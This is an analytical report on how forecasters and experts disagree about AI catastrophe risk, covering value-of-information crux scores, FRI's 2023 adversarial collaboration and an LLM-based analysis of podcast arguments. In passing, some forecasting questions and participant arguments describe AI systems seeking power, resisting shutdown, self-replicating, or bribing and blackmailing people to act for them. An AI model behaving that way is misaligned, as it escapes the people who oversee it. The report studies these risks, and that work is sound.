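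FRI's logarithmic scale also gives more weight to rare, dramatic events than a plain average of percentage-point changes would, which affects how cruxes rank. Brandt gave the inspection treaty even odds and the power-grid seizure one chance in ten thousand. The treaty question is about 38 times as strong as the power-grid question when measured by the average change in percentage points, but only about seven times as strong on FRI's scale. If Brandt gave the power-grid seizure one chance in a thousand, that question would be stronger than the treaty question on FRI's scale but still much weaker in percentage points.

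### Value of discrimination

A question can matter a great deal to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. VOD compares their disagreement now with the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer. To measure disagreement, FRI asks what Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob were right, and adds what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice were right. With J for disagreement, and a and b for the two estimates:

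J = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = J now − [P(C) × J if C + P(not C) × J if not C]

The two people will usually disagree about P(C) too, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. If Alice gives the crux 1% and Bob gives it 44%, their odds are 0.0101 and 0.786. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.089, or a probability of 8.2%.

Those figures come from the report's own example, in which the crux is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. The table compares that example with an invented one for Adams and Brandt, in which the crux is whether a government will force a company to shut down an AI system that has tried to gain power.

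| | Alice | Bob | Adams | Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of U now | 1% | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the answer to the crux is yes | 1% | 44% | 20% | 50% |
| Estimate of U if yes | 90% | 90% | 46% | 0.2% |
| Estimate of U if no | 0.1% | 0.7% | 26% | 0.8% |

Alice and Bob's disagreement is now 0.710. It would fall to zero if the answer were yes, since both would then give a probability of 90%, and to about 0.005 if the answer were no. The expected disagreement is 0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.005, which is just under 0.005, so VOD is about 0.705. This is 99.3% of the maximum possible VOD, 0.710.

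This crux scores so well because Alice and Bob agree almost exactly about what such growth would mean for humanity. Nearly all of the 39-point gap between them comes from their disagreement about whether it will happen. Learning the answer would therefore remove almost all of their disagreement, and FRI calls this a convergent crux. They won't necessarily meet in the middle, though. On the compromise odds, it is more likely that the growth never happens, in which case Bob would drop from 40% to 0.7% and Alice would hardly move.

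Adams and Brandt have a divergent crux, one whose answer they can expect to increase their disagreement. Adams would take a forced shutdown as evidence that training produces AI systems that seek power. Brandt would take it as evidence that the authorities step in before a problem gets out of control. A yes would therefore move them in opposite directions and widen the gap between them from 29.5 points to 45.8, while a no would narrow it to 25.2. The compromise probability of a yes is one in three, so the expected gap is about 32 points. On the logarithmic scale, disagreement rises from 0.570 to an expected 0.677, so VOD is −0.107, or about −19% of their initial disagreement.

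Under this formula, a question can't be a convergent crux for two people who give it the same odds. Each person's possible later estimates, weighted by those odds, must average out to their present one. When both people use the same odds, the expected gap between their estimates afterwards can't be smaller than the gap today, and the same holds on the logarithmic scale. A facilitator looking for questions that could bring Adams and Brandt together should therefore start with events that one of them expects and the other doesn't.

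### Limits of the scores

The averaging rule also limits the chance a sceptic can consistently give to a large rise in their estimate. Someone who puts U at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already averages to 0.1%, even if their estimate falls to zero in every other case. McCaslin and colleagues give the more extreme example of a person at one in a million, who can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 0.1%. A sceptic who says that probably nothing in the next few years will change their mind much may therefore be applying the rule correctly.

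One sceptic in FRI's study discovered the rule during a call. The sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would prompt a new forecast, and that it would almost certainly be higher. The sceptic then concluded that the present forecast must be too low and proposed multiplying it by ten. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities, seem to follow the rule fairly well. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 cases in which a crux resolved, and at every price level the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average before.

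Because of this limit, the highest possible VOI for someone at 0.1% is 0.0034, about a seventieth of the 0.244 available to someone at 25%. Dividing each person's VOI by their maximum allows a comparison between them, but it can mislead, because a sceptic's crux can score a high percentage while its raw VOI is small. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic at 1% and a worried forecaster at 25%, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, and the worried forecaster would move to 6.2% or 29.7%. The sceptic's crux reaches about 9.5% of its maximum and the worried forecaster's about 5%, but the worried forecaster's crux has more than five times the raw VOI.

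The conditional estimates are also hard to interpret. FRI asked participants for their probability of catastrophe if a given question resolved positively. Participants could have considered only the effect of the event itself, with everything else held fixed, or also what the event would reveal about the world. For example, a forecaster might think that new AI laws would reduce the risk, but that governments would pass them only after AI had done something frightening. That forecaster could reasonably give a higher probability of catastrophe if the laws pass. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in the broader sense, so they make few claims about whether any event would be good or bad in itself. An assembly deciding whether to recommend the laws needs to know what the laws would do, and these estimates don't isolate that effect.

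Two people may also imagine different events when they consider a "yes" answer to the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine one fighting off powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. Part of the measured disagreement is then about the question's wording.

Adding one condition to a question can also greatly change its score. Dai and colleagues scored questions written by AI models by how much market prices moved when the answers came in. For a market on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another model's question required both an arrest and charges. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 on the base-2 scale. The charges came four days later and moved it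 by only 0.002, because traders had already reacted. These are single price movements, whereas a true VOI would average over both possible answers. FRI's scores use people's predictions of how they would change their minds, rather than observed changes. Nobody can fully check those predictions until the questions resolve, mostly in 2030.

Finally, FRI's study scored each crux separately. In the small map of Adams's argument, learning only that premise 4 was true would raise Brandt's estimate from 0.5% to 10%, and learning only that premise 5 was true would raise it to 5%. Learning that both were true would raise it to 100%, because nothing else in that simplified example could prevent a catastrophe. This combined effect can't be predicted from the two separate results. Other questions overlap, so answering one makes the next nearly redundant, and their scores can't simply be added.

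McCaslin and colleagues tried asking superforecasters about combinations of four questions. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen combinations, each of which needs its own probability and estimate of U, so the method quickly becomes laborious. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's full breakdown of the problem, filling in one's own probabilities and calculating the result. That could show how the premises work together, but it requires someone to have already built a good enough model.

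### What to show a citizen

A member of an assembly has little use for a VOD of −19%. The four rows of the table would be more helpful: what each expert thinks now, how likely each thinks a yes is, and what each would think after a yes or a no. From these, a member could see that a forced shutdown would make Adams more worried and Brandt less worried, and ask them why. The second row would help members avoid giving too much weight to startling but very unlikely events. Organisers could still use the scores to choose which questions to present.

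The forecasting website Metaculus already uses a similar format publicly. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes "conditional pairs", in which forecasters give one forecast assuming an event happens and another assuming it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series set up with FRI, pairs the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 with each of four earlier indicators.

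Exact percentages may still suggest more knowledge than the experts have. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It uses the example of a die that has a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. The chance of rolling a star could reasonably be put at one in six if the question is how confident to be, or at four in six if the question is what is possible. Each cell of the table could hold such a range, and a wide one would show the assembly that the expert doesn't really know how to interpret a yes.

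## What concerned and sceptical forecasters found when they searched for cruxes

Adams and Brandt's estimates are hypothetical, but in 2023 FRI collected real ones from people who disagreed even more strongly. The study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

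Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time among people who already agreed with them. If either suspicion was right, longer and better conversations should have narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree jointly look for evidence that would change either side's mind.

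### Recruitment and method

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. To find 11 concerned participants, the researchers first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers, and generalist researchers who knew about AI, for people likely to put the risk above 10%.

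The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million for at least a million years. Adams's scenario, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, doesn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the study because they had come to see an AI "takeover" as more likely relative to such a catastrophe.

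The work ran through April and May 2023. FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had more to study. They read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar sceptical reading for the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would be persuaded by the case for concern than of whether concerned participants would be persuaded by the case for scepticism.

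Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also ran an online forum and stepped in a few times when the discussion there became combative. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour.

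Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle, which in the original report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, now refers to its "limits".

### A gap that hardly closed

By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

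The discussions seem to have contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

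The two groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not only about whether a few people could survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1% chance.

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with the median of all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Blake, the sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, the concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, Yael would go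 up to 30.5% while Blake would barely move, and the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If it were no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points. They seem to have applied the question's VOD score, a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale, directly to the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the two possible gaps, using the pair's compromise probability of 22% for a yes, gives 21.7 points. By either calculation, the best convergent crux that the participants found would remove about one point from the gap, mainly by reassuring people like Yael if nothing alarming turns up by 2030. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

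### Different questions for different groups

The table shows seven of the questions. Each cell gives the concerned group's median and then the sceptics' median, and the last column shows how informative each question was as a share of the maximum possible VOI. The figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other, because each median may come from a different person.

| Event, by 2030 | Chance of a yes | Chance of AI catastrophe after a yes | Share of maximum VOI |
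|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% |
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
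| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 0.29% / 0% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment. If experts of their choosing agreed that someone had found a solution that should work in principle, their median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic also gave such a solution a 5% chance, the same as the concerned group, but wouldn't have changed their forecast if it were found. Sceptics cared more about whether deadly technologies would exist and whether AI systems would be caught seeking power. Answering one group's questions would therefore often do little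 to change the other group's forecasts.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence than simply deferring to them. Participants didn't trust the other side in the same way. Gus, a sceptic, saw no reason to follow alignment researchers who reasoned so differently from him and hadn't been convincing so far. The question about those researchers was the strongest divergent crux, and would widen the median pair's gap from 30 points to about 33.

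Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They were whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles, whether AI would become a partisan issue, whether the US would require testing before deployment, and two questions about instrumental convergence. Some of these are common topics in public debate. The groups were 70 points apart on whether the US would require testing, but the median participant in each group expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from the answer.

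The two questions about instrumental convergence probably failed because of their wording. Both groups thought the idea mattered, but one question was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it. One concerned participant said this wouldn't be difficult to demonstrate, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have done so.

Participants disagreed about both how likely very fast economic growth is and what it would mean for AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would be unchanged, with the concerned and sceptical groups each split. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while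 others saw it as a sign of more dangerous systems to come.

### What the groups agreed on

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of intellectual work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They were also fairly close on whether AI would do serious harm within the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Serious harm included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in average well-being to below four on a ten-point scale. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, made this finding the main point of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

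The two groups agree less than their overall medians suggest. The concerned group put most of the risk before 2100, with medians of 35% for that period and 1% for the years from 2200 to 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6% and 20%. This difference is lost when a single question covers a thousand years and several kinds of harm, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over that long a span. The sceptics' answers do show that many of them weren't dismissing AI as harmless, though an assembly that heard "0.12%" might easily assume they were.

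### Four expectations and two ways of reasoning

Both groups expected highly capable AI this century, but part of their disagreement was about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected slow progress in robotics and long delays before businesses adopted new systems. Concerned participants argued that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without a body could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

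The groups also disagreed about how often capable systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Gus thought an AI could have any number of aims and put the chance that it would seek extinction at 15%, a figure Gus expected some other sceptics to find high. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never set out to exterminate them. Xander, from the concerned group, thought an AI could cause extinction without being hostile, because people live on a planet whose materials it could use for something else.

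Many sceptics doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone, because people are so widely scattered. Riley, from the concerned group, thought that a system prepared to kill most people would probably kill the rest too, either to remove a threat or as a side effect of building on a huge scale. Finally, sceptics had more faith in society's response. James thought that AI experts underestimated the safeguards people would put in place, while several concerned participants expected competition to make developers careless. The disagreements about goals and about society's response match premises 4 and 5 on Adams and Brandt's map. Similarly, the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions accepted that powerful AI would come but doubted that it would end in disaster.

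Rosenberg and colleagues thought that more general differences in how people reason lay behind these expectations. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves. Sceptics trusted historical patterns, in which the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought past patterns were a poor guide to something so new, and gave theory more weight.

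Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this is a difference of worldview. One pointed out that a difference of worldview would have to show up on other subjects too. If concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, however they usually reason. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't test the participants' reasoning on unrelated topics, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the disagreement comes from a difference of worldview.

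### The cruxes in December 2026

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but the one about mathematics appears to have been answered more than three years early. The question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the answer is yes unless the panel rules otherwise.

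Neither group had expected this to matter much. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The concerned group's median was 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no, so a yes would, if anything, have made them slightly less worried.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, reacted very differently. In an interview earlier in 2026, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson had discussed whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

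Patel's reaction doesn't show that the participants were wrong about themselves. Patel revised a forecast of when AI will surpass people, whereas the study was about whether AI will destroy them by 2100. The median participant in each group already expected very capable AI by then. But the sceptics' low estimates of the risk depended partly on their expecting slow progress, so a sceptic who revised their timeline as sharply as Patel would have good reason to revisit their estimate too. The wording of the question may also have hidden its importance, because it covered a single famous problem at any time before 2030, while Patel was responding to rapid advances across the whole subject.

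The study itself provides firmer evidence that people misjudge what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously.

Several other questions remain open, although recent events bear on them.

- The question about alignment researchers names Paul Christiano as one of the five. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which doesn't sound like someone who has halved their estimate. The other four could still produce a yes.
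- METR (October 2026), in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July, mainly because of their limited capabilities. That isn't a verdict on replication, resources and shutdown, but it hardly suggests that a yes was close. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong was also unsure what the question required, and thought one reading much harder to satisfy for models that need specialised hardware.
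- The US still has no federal law that requires testing before deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed.

Another question was whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. FRI has since announced that several models are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares models that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the best human forecasters narrowly ahead and expects parity in about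 six months. On either account, an AI system outperforming the superforecasters in 2030 looks much more likely now than it did to the participants in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts on 38 resolved questions from the earlier tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. An assembly therefore can't yet use these track records to decide which group to believe about 2100.

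### Why the groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding is probably not the main reason the two groups disagree. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones each group had written for its own side. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the explanation in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" is the better description because, as a commenter on the forum post noticed, the sceptics' summary omitted the first item on the concerned group's own list, that survival depends on many things going right.

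The cruxes may not have been good enough. Ten minutes is a short time to consider a complicated question, and some of the cruxes were badly worded. The search was fairly wide, though. Besides the 250 ideas, the researchers considered questions from McCaslin and colleagues, who had interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that no single question is likely to resolve a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. But their own example of Alice and Bob shows how one future event could explain almost all of a 39-point gap. They didn't find a question like that which would resolve before 2030.

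The short horizon is the better-supported explanation. The median sceptic thought AI would take more than four centuries to displace humans, so they would learn little from a few quiet years and thought a dramatic event before 2030 very unlikely. If this explanation is right, rapid progress should start to change sceptics' views once it happens. FRI could test this by asking the same 22 people again, now that AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics.

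Differences in worldview would explain why each group trusted its own kind of expert and why people drew different conclusions from the same evidence. But the evidence for these differences comes from participants' comments, not from measurement, and "worldview" can easily become a label for any disagreement left unexplained.

Karger and colleagues favour a different explanation for the earlier tournament, that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. But someone who sincerely expects a disaster in 2050 would also make extreme forecasts only about the long term. The overestimates of others' worry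 are harder to explain that way.

Adversarial collaborations also rarely convert anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run experiments together, whereas the participants in FRI's study had only arguments and forecasts, and most of their questions would not be resolved for years.

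The study of 22 people shows that well-informed, well-paid opponents can spend two months on this question and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. FRI chose the participants for their views, so the study can't measure how common those views are. It also can't separate scepticism from forecasting experience, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group consisted of domain experts. The ranking of most of the cruxes could also be due to chance.

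Individual answers were also unstable. When participants spent ten minutes on whether the US would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, the concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 15%. When they spent an hour on whether it would adopt at least five of the twelve, the medians were 36% and 50%. The slightly higher threshold could explain why the concerned group's median fell, but not why the sceptics' more than tripled.

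## Premises extracted from experts' public speech

Many people who shape public opinion about AI would never join a study like FRI's, but they do give long interviews. Koçak and colleagues use language models to break interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and find where the speakers disagree. Fridman, an AI researcher, talks to each guest for two or three hours. Because the software works from recordings, it can compare two guests who have never met. The study first came out in 2025, and a revision in September 2026 changed the method and some of the findings.

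### From an interview to a chain of premises

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do most of the tasks independently, and a third compares their answers and settles on a final one. According to the 2025 version, the software first cuts each transcript into segments of ten to twenty minutes and summarises what the guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's own views.

The models pick out the guest's conclusions from each summary, meaning the claims where a line of reasoning ends. They list the premises the guest gave for each conclusion, add any that the argument needs but the guest left out, and label every premise as a definition, current fact, forecast, cause or evaluation. Then they link the premises into a chain. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow runs from a premise to what it implies, and a caret attaches a value judgement to a state of affairs.

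The models infer missing premises by assuming that the speaker is trying to be coherent, though not necessarily honest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, told Fridman that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The comparison supports his pessimism only if nobody has done this before, so the models added the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

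The revision contains 1,943 conclusions, and the typical argument has five premises. At least one premise is implicit for 76% of the conclusions. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left 32% of causal claims, 40% of definitions and 43% of evaluations for the models to infer.

The models next sort the conclusions by topic and by whether they are optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 are optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, gives 9,182 pairs. The models then check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair, and they classify 7,526 pairs (82%) as incompatible.

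For each of these contradictory pairs, the models look for divergences, which are points where the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing, and identify which divergences depend on others. Suppose Adams and Brandt disagree about licensing AI developers only because they disagree about whether developers can control AI. The disagreement about control is a root divergence, and the one about licensing is derivative.

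### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, concluded that people overstate catastrophic risks such as a rogue superintelligence, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. One of his premises is that everyone will have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Another is that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting, decisive lead.

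Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run and compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about its behaviour would last. He also argued that people can recover from a breach of computer security but not from an existential failure.

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. Their root disagreements include how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun's trust in countermeasures seems to depend on his views on both questions, since developers can learn from mistakes only if the mistakes are survivable and leave time to respond. Brandt's argument that smaller accidents would provoke a clampdown rests on the same assumptions.

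A root divergence isn't necessarily a crux. LeCun's chain reaches its conclusion by three parallel routes, so he could concede one and keep his view because of the other two. Nobody asked LeCun FRI's questions about changes of mind, and his answers can't be inferred from the chain. In the 2025 version, a plus sign between premises can mean either that the argument needs all of them or that any one is enough.

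These two conclusions may also not contradict each other. Nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, but most people think the risk is manageable. LeCun could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still think the danger is overstated. The two experts would then disagree partly about how much safety is enough, which is a question of values.

### How often each type of premise divides the guests

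If guests mention many facts, some of their disagreements will be about facts by chance. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each premise type's share of the root divergences with an expected share. To calculate the expected share, they pool the premises from both chains in each contradictory pair, find the proportion that belongs to each type, and average those proportions across all the pairs.

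The 2025 version includes an earlier pair of chains, with 12 premises for LeCun and 31 for Yampolskiy. Of these 43 premises, 20 are current facts, eight are causal claims, six are forecasts, five are evaluations and four are definitions. If the models were equally likely to find a root divergence at any premise, 46.5% of root divergences would concern current facts and 18.6% would concern causes.

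The table gives the results from the 2026 revision for three debates. Each cell shows the actual share of root divergences, followed by the expected share.

| Premise type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship and social relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% / 28.6% | 37.8% / 29.0% | 42.3% / 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% / 10.7% | 47.8% / 18.9% | 10.7% / 12.1% |
| Current fact | 19.0% / 38.6% | 7.5% / 33.8% | 6.9% / 34.2% |
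| Evaluation | 11.1% / 16.6% | 6.7% / 15.8% | 29.6% / 25.7% |
| Definition | 4.0% / 5.5% | 0.2% / 2.5% | 10.4% / 4.1% |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root divergences. Koçak and colleagues write that opposing sides rarely divide over current facts, but such disputes make up 19% of the root divergences. The comparison shows only that guests dispute facts much less often than they mention them, which isn't very surprising, because people often cite facts that they expect everyone to accept. For example, one of the facts in Yampolskiy's chain is that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.

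The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so one unusual conclusion can affect about a hundred pairs. The researchers therefore repeatedly drew random samples of conclusions, rather than pairs, and recalculated the results. Causal claims exceeded their expected share by 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9), and forecasts exceeded theirs by 15 points (11.1 to 19). Only the small difference for definitions could easily be due to chance. The procedure treats conclusions from the same guest as separate evidence, so these intervals are somewhat too narrow if those conclusions tend to be similar.

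### Jobs and companionship

Optimists and pessimists about jobs contradicted each other in only 37% of pairs. One guest may say that AI will take over tedious tasks, and another that the profits will go to a few companies, and both can be right. An audience that hears one hopeful and one gloomy speaker on jobs therefore can't assume that they disagree. Where the guests did contradict each other, nearly half of the root divergences were over forecasts, such as whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones as they have in the past.

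Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The software traced their disagreement to two causal questions: whether the gains will be concentrated in a few hands, and whether displaced workers will adjust without help from policy. It also found two questions of value: whether the transition is desirable given the stability people lose, and whether a change that is good on average justifies policy action.

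On companionship, only 26% of pairs were contradictory. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the company behind the companion app Replika, has figures showing that it reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute them, but in the software's comparison he disputes whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good they are supposed to measure. More data on loneliness wouldn't settle this. The software classed all the roots of this disagreement as evaluations, although a question about what counts as real connection could as easily be one of definition.

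Koçak and colleagues conclude that values and definitions play a distinctively larger role in the companionship debate. Value judgements make up 30% of its root divergences, compared with 11% for existential risk and 7% for jobs. But guests make more value judgements when they talk about companionship, which raises the expected share. The actual share is only four points above the expected share, with an interval from nearly nine points below to 17 above, and the interval for definitions also includes zero. Causal claims are still the largest group and the only one clearly above its expected share.

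### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 version drew on 463 transcripts and compared opposing guests on existential risk and jobs, but not companionship. It had only 82 conclusions about existential risk. It treated forecasts as a kind of factual premise but counted them separately, and it called evaluations "moral" premises. It looked for a single root divergence in each pair, at the earliest point where the two chains conflicted, while the revision allows several.

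For existential risk, the shares of three premise types hardly changed. Causal claims made up 37% of root divergences in 2025, forecasts 27% and current facts 19%. But definitions fell from 17% to 4%, and evaluations rose from 1% to 11%. The old rule of choosing the earliest conflict probably explains some of this shift. Speakers tend to define their terms early in an argument and judge the outcome at the end, so the rule would favor definitions and miss values. The collection of conclusions also changed, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the rule's effect.

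The findings on jobs were less stable. In the 2025 version, which had only 39 contradictory pairs, causal claims made up 59% of the root divergences and values made up none. In the revision, which has 869 pairs, forecasts are the largest group. A government relying on the first version would have funded research into how automation affects employment, but with the revision it might have put more effort into forecasting.

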